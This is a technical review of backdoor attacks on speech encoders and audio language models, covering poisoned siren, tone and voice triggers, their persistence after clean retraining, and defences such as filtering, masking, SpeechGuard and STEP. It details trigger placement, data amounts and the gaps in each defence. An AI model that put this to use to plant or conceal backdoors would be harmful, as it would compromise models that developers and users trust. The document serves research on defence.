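### Two goals for a shared encoder

Yun and colleagues attacked HuBERT and WavLM, two speech encoders that developers download and adapt to many tasks. They used versions with 12 main layers and 95 million parameters. The attacker changes the encoder and publishes it without knowing how others will use it.

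The attack trains the encoder on pairs of recordings, one clean and one with a natural sound such as a siren. On the recording with the siren, it trains the fourth layer's output to point in a fixed direction whatever the person says, so that later layers receive little information about the speech. On the clean recording, it continues the encoder's original training exercise to preserve the encoder's normal abilities. In that exercise, software sorts short stretches of sound into groups and hides some of the stretches, and the encoder predicts which group each hidden stretch belongs to. The original groups are not public, so the attacker makes new ones from the encoder's own output.

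Planting the backdoor took about 115 hours of speech. With that amount, the siren caused a word error rate of 98.4% in transcription. The rate fell to 81.6% with half as much speech and to 25.4% with a quarter.

The next table shows the results for HuBERT with a siren at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. Higher is better for accuracy and translation score, and lower is better for the error rates.

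| Task and measure | Backdoored, no siren | Untampered, siren | Backdoored, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 98.4% |
| Speech sounds, error rate | 5.4% | 8.2% | 99.8% |
| Spoken keywords, accuracy | 94.3% | 93.3% | 28.0% |
| Speaker's intent, accuracy | 98.2% | 95.5% | 6.6% |
| Translation into German, score | 15.9 | 14.2 | 0.9 |
| Emotion, accuracy | 61.3% | 61.2% | 34.7% |
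| Speaker identification, accuracy | 76.9% | 79.1% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.5% | 6.1% | 31.3% |
| Who speaks when, error rate | 6.6% | 6.8% | 25.3% |

The siren did little harm to the untampered encoder, so the backdoor causes nearly all of the damage. Many of the earlier studies lack this comparison. Without the siren, the backdoored encoder performed about as well as the untampered one on eight of the tasks. In speaker identification, however, its accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 81.9% for the untampered encoder, and it fell to 70.2% when the trigger was a barking dog.

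The choice of layer affected which tasks the siren could disrupt. When the researchers targeted the last layer instead of the fourth, transcription still collapsed, but speaker identification kept an accuracy of 74.3%. Speaker identification systems also use the earlier layers, which the attack had left largely intact. Targeting the third layer had almost no effect on transcription, although targeting the second or fourth disrupted it. The paper does not explain why the third layer differed, and chance variation in a single training run could have caused the result.

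A backdoor can sit in a late layer. *You Are the Trigger*, which used one person's voice as the trigger, located the response in the last third of Whisper's encoder. The researchers took 16 recordings that triggered the response in only one of two backdoored models. When they copied the output of a single late layer from that model into the other, the other model produced the response for 12 of the 16.

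### A quieter siren and a combination of sounds

Yun and colleagues varied the level of the siren both when they planted the backdoor and when they tested it. The labels for these two levels appear to be swapped in their results table, because the values match the rest of the paper only if the labels are reversed. With the labels reversed, the word error rates for transcription are as follows.

| Siren in the test | Untampered | Planted at 10 dB | Planted at 15 dB | Planted at 20 dB |
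|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 14.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 88.2% |
| 15 dB | 12.9% | 93.1% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| 20 dB | 12.3% | 53.7% | 82.2% | 93.4% |
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 11.5% |

An encoder trained on a louder siren often missed one at 20 decibels, while an encoder trained at 20 decibels responded strongly. However, training with the quieter siren made the backdoor less effective in speaker verification. The equal error rate was 15.5% when the siren was at 20 decibels in both training and testing, compared with 31.3% when it was at 10 decibels in both.

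The encoder can also learn to respond to sounds in a particular order. When it was trained with a beep followed by a bark, that sequence caused a word error rate of 81.9%. Neither sound alone raised the rate above 14.9%, and the reverse order gave 12.5%. An attacker could therefore use everyday sounds with less risk of setting off the backdoor by chance.

### The siren in a room

The researchers tested playback only for transcription, using 204 recordings and a tablet placed 1 metre from a laptop's microphone. With speech alone, playback raised the backdoored system's word error rate from 11.46% to 16.56%. The rate was 80.71% when the same loudspeaker played both the speech and the siren, and 82.74% when a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the microphone played the siren.

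The untampered system also did worse in these two tests, with error rates of about 25%, so the backdoor accounts for 56 to 58 percentage points of the total error. The backdoor still worked during speech, whereas the ultrasonic tone that Koffas and colleagues played to a phone worked only in silence. But the siren lasted a second and was as loud as the speech, so people in the room would have heard it clearly.

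### What clean retraining changes

Retraining on clean recordings may not remove a backdoor. In the earlier training formula, a recording changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's strength in that recording. If no clean recording contains the siren, the siren's feature stays near zero and its weight barely changes. The backdoor then weakens only if training changes other parameters it depends on.

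It therefore matters which parameters the developer retrains. In eight of the nine tasks in the siren experiments, the standard procedure leaves the encoder fixed and trains only a small component added for the task. The backdoor's survival in those tasks mainly shows that the added component cannot repair the encoder. The ninth task, transcription, is a stronger test because it retrains the encoder too. After 25,000 training steps on ten hours of speech, the siren still caused a word error rate of 98.4%.

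Much longer retraining removed most of the effect. When the developer retrained on at least 80 hours of speech for 80,000 larger steps, about 12.8 times as much training, the word error rate with the siren fell below 20%, compared with 14.4% for an untampered system given the same siren. An attacker who used twice as much speech to plant the backdoor regained some of the effect when the developer retrained on up to 60 hours, but not on more. Few other audio tasks have that much labelled data.

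Pruning was less useful. After the researchers removed 60% of the neurons, the error rate with the siren was still 37.3%, and the rate for clean speech had doubled from 11.4% to 23.4%.

*You Are the Trigger* separately tests retraining on unrelated speech and retraining that includes the trigger with correct transcripts. The table shows the attack success rates for two target speakers.

| Model and target speaker | Before retraining | Speech from another dataset | Same dataset, without the target | Same dataset, with the target |
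|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

In Whisper, retraining on almost any clean speech removed the backdoor. In the audio language model, only training that included the target's voice removed it for both speakers, as the formula predicts. When the trigger is an added sound, the equivalent is training on similar noise with correct labels, as with the hydraulic lift in the Whisper experiments. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to include many kinds of noise and hope that one is similar enough.

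### From clicks and sirens to quiet shaped noise

The encoder should play the same role for shaped noise, because later parts of the model can respond only to information that the encoder passes on. Clean retraining probably has the same limits too, since the argument requires only that the trigger is missing from the clean data. Low background hum may be an exception, because ordinary recordings often contain it, so clean retraining might weaken a backdoor that responds to similar noise.

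Planting the response may be harder with quiet noise. The loud click barely changed the output of a clean encoder, and a faint tone would probably change it less. An attacker who can poison only the later parts may then have too little signal to train them on. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, report high success rates even with short or low-amplitude everyday sounds. They used a poisoning rate of 5% and sounds such as birdsong and rain, which are not shaped to specific frequencies.

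Steady noise would not need repeating, because it runs through the whole recording. But faint noise stands out mainly in pauses, so it could have the same problem as a single click when the attacker wants to replace an entire transcript.

The playback results are the least likely to apply to frequency-shaped noise. In the siren test, the room measured about 60 decibels with the loudspeaker off and 80 while it played. Noise 45 decibels below the playback would be at 35 decibels, about 25 below the room's background sound. Noise in a narrow band might still stand out if the room were quiet at those frequencies. Neither the click nor the siren experiments tested noise confined to chosen bands, or any trigger more than 20 decibels below the speech.

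### The search for real cases

Two web searches in October 2026 found no documented case of a published or deployed audio model with a learned backdoor triggered by an added sound. The searches did not include news archives or incident databases, so a report of one could still exist.

The closest match was a different kind of attack. In early 2024, the security firm JFrog reported roughly 100 uploads to the model-sharing site Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when a user loaded them (l33tdawg, 2024, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*). The uploads relied on code that runs on the user's computer, not on a response that a model learned from recordings. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations.

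*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a scan of 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories as real-world evidence for backdoors built into a model's structure. Unlike a response learned through poisoned audio, such a backdoor can survive even if the developer resets all the parameters and retrains from scratch, because the extra structure is still there.

Government research has also relied on artificial cases. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, produced clean and compromised models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. The agency reported that models sometimes develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, for example by recognising cows from the grass around them. If a published model responded strangely to a noise, that would therefore not prove that anyone had planted the response.

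## Detecting and removing added noise

A developer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to keep the trigger from reaching it. One way is to change every recording before the model receives it. For example, voice activity detection stopped the noise attack on audio language models by cutting out the pauses. Another way is to test each recording and hold back the suspicious ones.

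### Filtering, resampling and compression

Low-pass filtering and downsampling remove a 21,000-hertz tone, but shaped noise can also lie within the frequency range of speech. A 4,000-hertz cut-off leaves about 60 of the 80 mel bands described earlier, and a trigger in any of them passes through the filter.

Experiments with adversarial examples show that the effect of lowering the sample rate depends heavily on the frequency of the added sound. *ALIF* (2024), which attacks commercial speech recognisers, reports that an earlier attack called OCCAM, whose disturbance was in the high frequencies, failed completely after software reduced its audio to 12,000 samples per second and then restored the original rate. ALIF's examples still succeeded 38.64% of the time after the same treatment, and 20.45% of the time after a reduction to 8,000 samples per second.

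A filter's effect on accuracy depends heavily on whether the model was trained with it. Xiong and colleagues applied a 3,400-hertz low-pass filter to speaker-identification networks trained on unfiltered speech. Accuracy fell from 98.89% to 13.59% in one network and from 99.56% to 13.39% in another. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) trained the speech recogniser Kaldi from scratch for each frequency range. Its word error rate was 6.40% with only 300 to 3,000 hertz, 5.90% with the full range, and 5.55% with 200 to 7,000 hertz. The comparison is loose because recognising speakers and recognising words are different tasks, but a network that has never received filtered speech is likely to handle it badly.

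Filtering before training also removes any trigger outside the remaining band from the training data, so the model cannot learn to respond to it. The recordings with false labels remain, but they no longer share an added sound.

A more selective filter may damage the speech less. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a backdoor in software that cleans up noisy recordings, and reports how four filters affected the attack and a computed speech-quality score.

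| Filter | Attack success rate | Change in speech quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.39% | −0.26% |
| Low-pass | 99.88% | −15.33% |
| Gaussian | 71.24% | −10.11% |
| Median | 67.96% | −9.00% |
| Wiener | 44.42% | −4.15% |

In the paper's results, the filter that weakened the attack most also harmed quality least, which is evidence against its conclusion that such filters face an unavoidable trade-off between stopping the backdoor and preserving quality. A Wiener filter estimates how much of the sound at each frequency is noise and turns down the frequencies where noise dominates. An attack success rate of 44.42% is still far too high to be safe, but the triggers in this attack are clean audio, and a filter designed to remove noise might work better against a noise trigger.

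Cruder changes to the audio have worked poorly as defenses. *EmoBack* (2024), in which the trigger is an emotional tone of voice, tested coarser rounding of the samples, median filtering and lower sampling rates. None reduced the attack much without also harming clean accuracy. Lan and colleagues deleted a random share of the samples in each recording, which stopped their computed noise but significantly lowered clean accuracy. They call this a filter, but it does not select frequencies. Deleting a tenth of the samples shortens the recording and turns a 1,000-hertz tone into a rough one near 1,111 hertz, and it distorts speech in the same way.

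Compression is harder to judge. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) tried mu-law compression as a defence against adversarial sounds played before speech. This method, long used in telephony, converts each sample x, on a scale from −1 to 1, with

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1 + 255|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

and then rounds the result, usually to one of 256 levels. The levels are close together for quiet samples, at about 1/5,900 of the maximum amplitude, and far apart for loud ones, at about 1/23. A tone 45 decibels below full scale has an amplitude of 1/178. In loud speech the rounding errors can exceed the tone, but in a pause the tone spans more than 30 levels and comes through almost intact. Mu-law compression would therefore preserve a faint trigger where a model can most easily detect it.

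MP3 and similar formats discard sounds that speech drowns out, so they might remove more of the added noise. A web search in October 2026 found no test of either kind of compression against a backdoor triggered by added noise. Compression could also activate some backdoors, as Xiong and colleagues list a 2025 attack that uses audio compression as the trigger.

### Removing what people cannot hear

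Hidden noise depends on a mismatch in which the model receives sounds that a listener misses. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried to remove that mismatch by deleting the inaudible parts of every recording. Their software calculates the hearing threshold H for each frame n and frequency k, using the same kind of masking model as MP3, and compares it with the level S of the recording:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

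Multiplying the spectrum by M deletes every component at or below the threshold. The setting Φ, in decibels, raises the threshold so that the filter also deletes sounds that are just audible. The filter should remove a trigger that speech makes inaudible, and an attacker who makes the trigger strong enough to pass the filter also makes it audible.

Kaldi stayed accurate under this filtering when it had been trained on filtered speech. Its word error rate was 6.10% with Φ at 0 and the audio also limited to 200 to 7,000 hertz. An ordinary Kaldi model's error rate rose from 5.90% on unfiltered speech to 8.74% on filtered speech, so it had been relying partly on sounds that people supposedly can't hear.

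The researchers then tested the system against an attacker who knows every detail of the filter. The attacker used adversarial examples to try to make the system transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report".

| System | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
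| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

Filtering at the true threshold stopped no attacks, though it made the noise somewhat louder. Only the aggressive settings prevented nearly all of them, and at 14 decibels the word error rate rose to 7.83%. The average noise increase that the paper highlights, 24.33 decibels, comes from the 12-decibel setting and is based on two successful examples. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could easily distinguish the examples made for the filtered system from untouched recordings.

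Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their filter only on adversarial examples, and a web search in October 2026 found no test of it on a backdoor. The earlier example of a 20-decibel tone suggests that the filter would delete the tone whenever speech masks it, but that at 1,000 hertz the tone would remain in a pause until Φ reached 17, a more aggressive setting than any in the experiments.

The filter therefore guarantees only that someone could hear any trigger that remains under the assumed listening conditions. It would not remove a faint tone that people miss at low volume or in a noisy room. It would also let through a siren or a car horn, which people hear but ignore.

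### SpeechGuard: flagging a recording and masking the trigger

A defender can check each recording for signs of a trigger before deciding how to treat it. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026; first published at a 2024 conference) combines a test for suspicious recordings with a method for repairing them. The defender needs some clean recordings and the model's output probabilities, but not its parameters or training data.

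The test is a version of STRIP, the older detector that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. It mixes the incoming recording with 100 others, each 10 decibels quieter, and asks the model to classify every mixture. Mixing should make the model less certain about an ordinary recording, while a strong trigger keeps the answer on the attacker's chosen word. The detector measures the uncertainty as the average entropy:

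$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Here p is the probability the model gives word i in mixture n. With ten words, the entropy is 3.32 bits if all of them are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain. The defender measures the entropy for 1,000 clean recordings and sets a limit so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, fall below it. The defender then treats any recording below the limit as suspicious. Because the formula measures how confident the model is about each mixture, not whether its answers agree, a clean recording could also score low if the model were confidently right about some mixtures and confidently wrong about others.

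Suspicious recordings go to the second stage, which divides the sound into small cells by time and frequency. An ideal mask keeps the cells where the speech is stronger than the trigger and deletes the rest. Since the defender cannot measure speech and trigger separately in a new recording, a small neural network learns to predict the mask from the sound. The software then applies the mask and converts the result back into audio for the model to classify.

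Xin and Lv tested a convolutional and a recurrent network on both a set of ten spoken commands and a set of ten spoken digits, at a poisoning rate of 1%. They describe one of their triggers, a pulse at 6,000 hertz, as ultrasonic and inaudible. By Terhardt's formula, people can hear a tone at that frequency from about 2 decibels, so the pulse is an example of narrow-band sound within the speech range. The table shows how many triggers the test missed when it flagged 1% of clean recordings, and how the mask affected triggered and clean recordings.

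| Task and network | Trigger | Triggers missed | Attack success after masking | Correct answers after masking | Accuracy lost on clean recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, convolutional | Random noise | 0% | 2.27% | 61.09% | 36.46 points |
| | Environmental noise | 1.50% | 4.11% | 86.98% | 10.59 points |
| | 6,000-hertz pulse | 0.70% | 2.66% | 94.07% | 3.25 points |
| Commands, recurrent | Random noise | 2.90% | 1.15% | 61.21% | 31.75 points |
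| | Environmental noise | 16.10% | 1.49% | 86.37% | 7.76 points |
| | 6,000-hertz pulse | 9.95% | 1.08% | 95.18% | 0.63 points |
| Digits, convolutional | Random noise | 0% | 0.76% | 86.98% | 14.10 points |
| | Environmental noise | 0% | 6.46% | 91.60% | 9.05 points |
| | 6,000-hertz pulse | 1.50% | 9.38% | 91.32% | 9.05 points |
| Digits, recurrent | Random noise | 5.85% | 2.91% | 72.65% | 28.38 points |
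| | Environmental noise | 11.40% | 0.35% | 93.27% | 5.90 points |
| | 6,000-hertz pulse | 7.30% | 7.14% | 93.13% | 7.00 points |

Before masking, every attack succeeded at least 97.95% of the time. The mask brought all of them below 10%, but how much it impaired recognition of the commands depended on the trigger's spectrum. Random noise covers the whole frequency range, so the mask has to delete many cells that also contain speech. The 6,000-hertz pulse occupies only a few cells, and removing it left the commands almost as recognisable as before. Shaped noise should be easier to mask when its band is narrower.

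The accuracy losses in the last column apply only to clean recordings that the first stage flags by mistake. If it flags 5% of them and accuracy on those recordings falls by 36.46 points, overall accuracy falls by 1.8 points. Missed triggers matter more for security. In the recurrent network for commands, the test missed 16.10% of recordings with environmental noise, so the mask was never applied to them. If all of them set off the backdoor, the attack would succeed about 17% of the time against both stages together. Accepting false alarms on 5% of clean recordings would lower that rate to about 8%.

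The mask's training is the weakest part of the method. Xin and Lv calculated the correct masks for 100 triggered recordings by comparing the recordings with "corresponding clean samples". A defender who flags a suspicious recording does not have a clean version of it. Another recording of the same word would not line up in time, and the defender would first have to guess the word. The masking results may therefore be better than a real defender could achieve.

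A faint, steady tone would also test the method differently, because even an ideal mask leaves the tone in time-frequency cells where the speech is stronger. The mask would therefore remove the tone mainly in pauses, much as voice activity detection does.

### STEP: two tests of the model's answers

Wang and colleagues' detector, STEP, needs only the model's final answer, not its probabilities. It checks whether the answer stays the same after changes to the input that should destroy its meaning, and whether the answer changes after alterations that should not matter.

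For the first test, the software mixes the recording x with another person's speech r:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)r$$

A lower α leaves less of the original recording. The model's answer for a clean recording should often change, while a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. The second test applies mild changes, such as added noise, room echo, a low-pass filter, resampling or a different speed. People would still understand the words, and a good model should too, but these changes can damage a trigger that depends on an exact frequency or a particular room.

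Suppose a poisoned model answers "stop" whenever a recording contains a certain tone. The defender makes ten altered copies of a clean recording of "left" and ten altered copies of the same recording with the tone added. The model's answers in this invented example are as follows.

| Altered copy | Clean "left" | "Left" with the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original, for comparison | left | stop |
| Mixed with "yes" | yes | stop |
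| Mixed with "go" | left | stop |
| Mixed with "down" | down | stop |
| Mixed with "right" | right | stop |
| Mixed with "off" | off | stop |
| Faint noise added | left | stop |
| Room echo added | left | stop |
| Low-pass filter | left | left |
| Resampled | left | stop |
| Played 5% faster | left | left |

The model's answer for the clean recording changes in four of the five mixtures and in none of the mild variants. With the tone added, the answer never changes in the mixtures but changes in two mild variants, because the filter removes the tone and the higher speed shifts its frequency. Both results with the tone are unusual for a clean recording.

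The real detector makes 26 queries for each recording: 15 mixtures at three strengths and 11 mild changes. It learns the normal pattern of flips from clean recordings alone, then scores how far a new recording departs from that pattern on each test. It combines the scores, giving more weight to the test that varies less for clean recordings.

Wang and colleagues attacked a speaker-recognition network in seven ways and measured the detector's performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a random triggered recording a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing yields 50% and perfect separation yields 100%.

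| Trigger | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate | STRIP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tone | 99.97% | 0.51% | 99.97% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 100.00% | 0.06% | 99.97% |
| Environmental sound | 99.85% | 0.31% | 100.00% |
| Raised pitch with added sound | 97.34% | 8.47% | 91.61% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 97.65% | 6.78% | 76.56% |
| Musical effects | 94.96% | 8.13% | 88.42% |
| Room echo | 95.67% | 7.53% | 76.23% |
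| Average | 97.92% | 4.54% | 90.39% |

STRIP was already nearly perfect for the first three triggers, which add a sound. STEP's advantage comes from the others, which change the speech itself. The researchers confirmed this by running each test separately. For the simple tone, the mixtures alone gave an equal error rate of 0.94%, compared with 17.47% for the mild changes. For room echo, the mixtures gave 43.91%, little better than guessing, while the mild changes gave 6.56%.

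Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one recording in 10,000 carries a tone, an error rate of 0.51% means about 51 false alarms for each real trigger. At the average rate of 4.54%, there would be about 454. A service could ask users to repeat themselves when a recording is flagged, but it could not treat every alarm as an attack.

Wang and colleagues do not say how loud their simple tone is, which could matter a great deal. If a model detects a faint tone mainly in pauses, mixing in another person's speech fills those pauses, and the backdoor may stop working before the first test can expose it. The most relevant evidence comes from a further speaker verification experiment using Zhai and colleagues' published code, in which STEP reached an AUROC of 99.8% and an equal error rate of 1.2%. If the code used the original level, 45 decibels below the loudest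 speech, STEP can also detect quiet tones.

The detector became less accurate when Wang and colleagues changed both the task and the type of network. For spoken commands, its equal error rate was 10.6% with a convolutional network and 11.7% with a recurrent one. In loudspeaker tests with three phones, it caught every triggered recording that fooled the model, but the researchers report no false-alarm rate for clean speech recorded in the same way.

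All of these systems output a name, a command, or a yes or no. Transcripts and free-form answers are harder to compare, because a few words may change without any trigger. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how similar two transcripts are instead of counting flips, but they have not tested this. STEP therefore has no results yet for speech recognisers such as Whisper or for audio language models.

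### Triggers that add no noise

Removing noise cannot help when the trigger is a change in the timing of the speech. The attack by Xiong and colleagues delays some frequencies more than others and adds no sound. It succeeded 97.00% of the time on average. Reversing the exact delay cut the success rate to 0.10%, but a defender would have to know the delay. Low-pass filtering did not stop the attack, which succeeded 98.21% of the time in the one network that still recognised filtered speech well (94.13% accuracy).

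A speaker's ordinary voice can also be the trigger, so the recording itself may be unaltered. In *You Are the Trigger*, the voice of the actor Judi Dench made the speech recognisers Whisper and Parakeet produce the attacker's phrase in 90.2% and 97.0% of new recordings, respectively. Other people's voices triggered the response in at most 1.7% of recordings in the main test. Four other target voices were less reliable triggers in Whisper, with success rates of 49.9% to 67.7%. Limiting Judi Dench's recordings to the telephone range of 300 to 3,400 hertz reduced Whisper's rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, but the result varied greatly between training runs.
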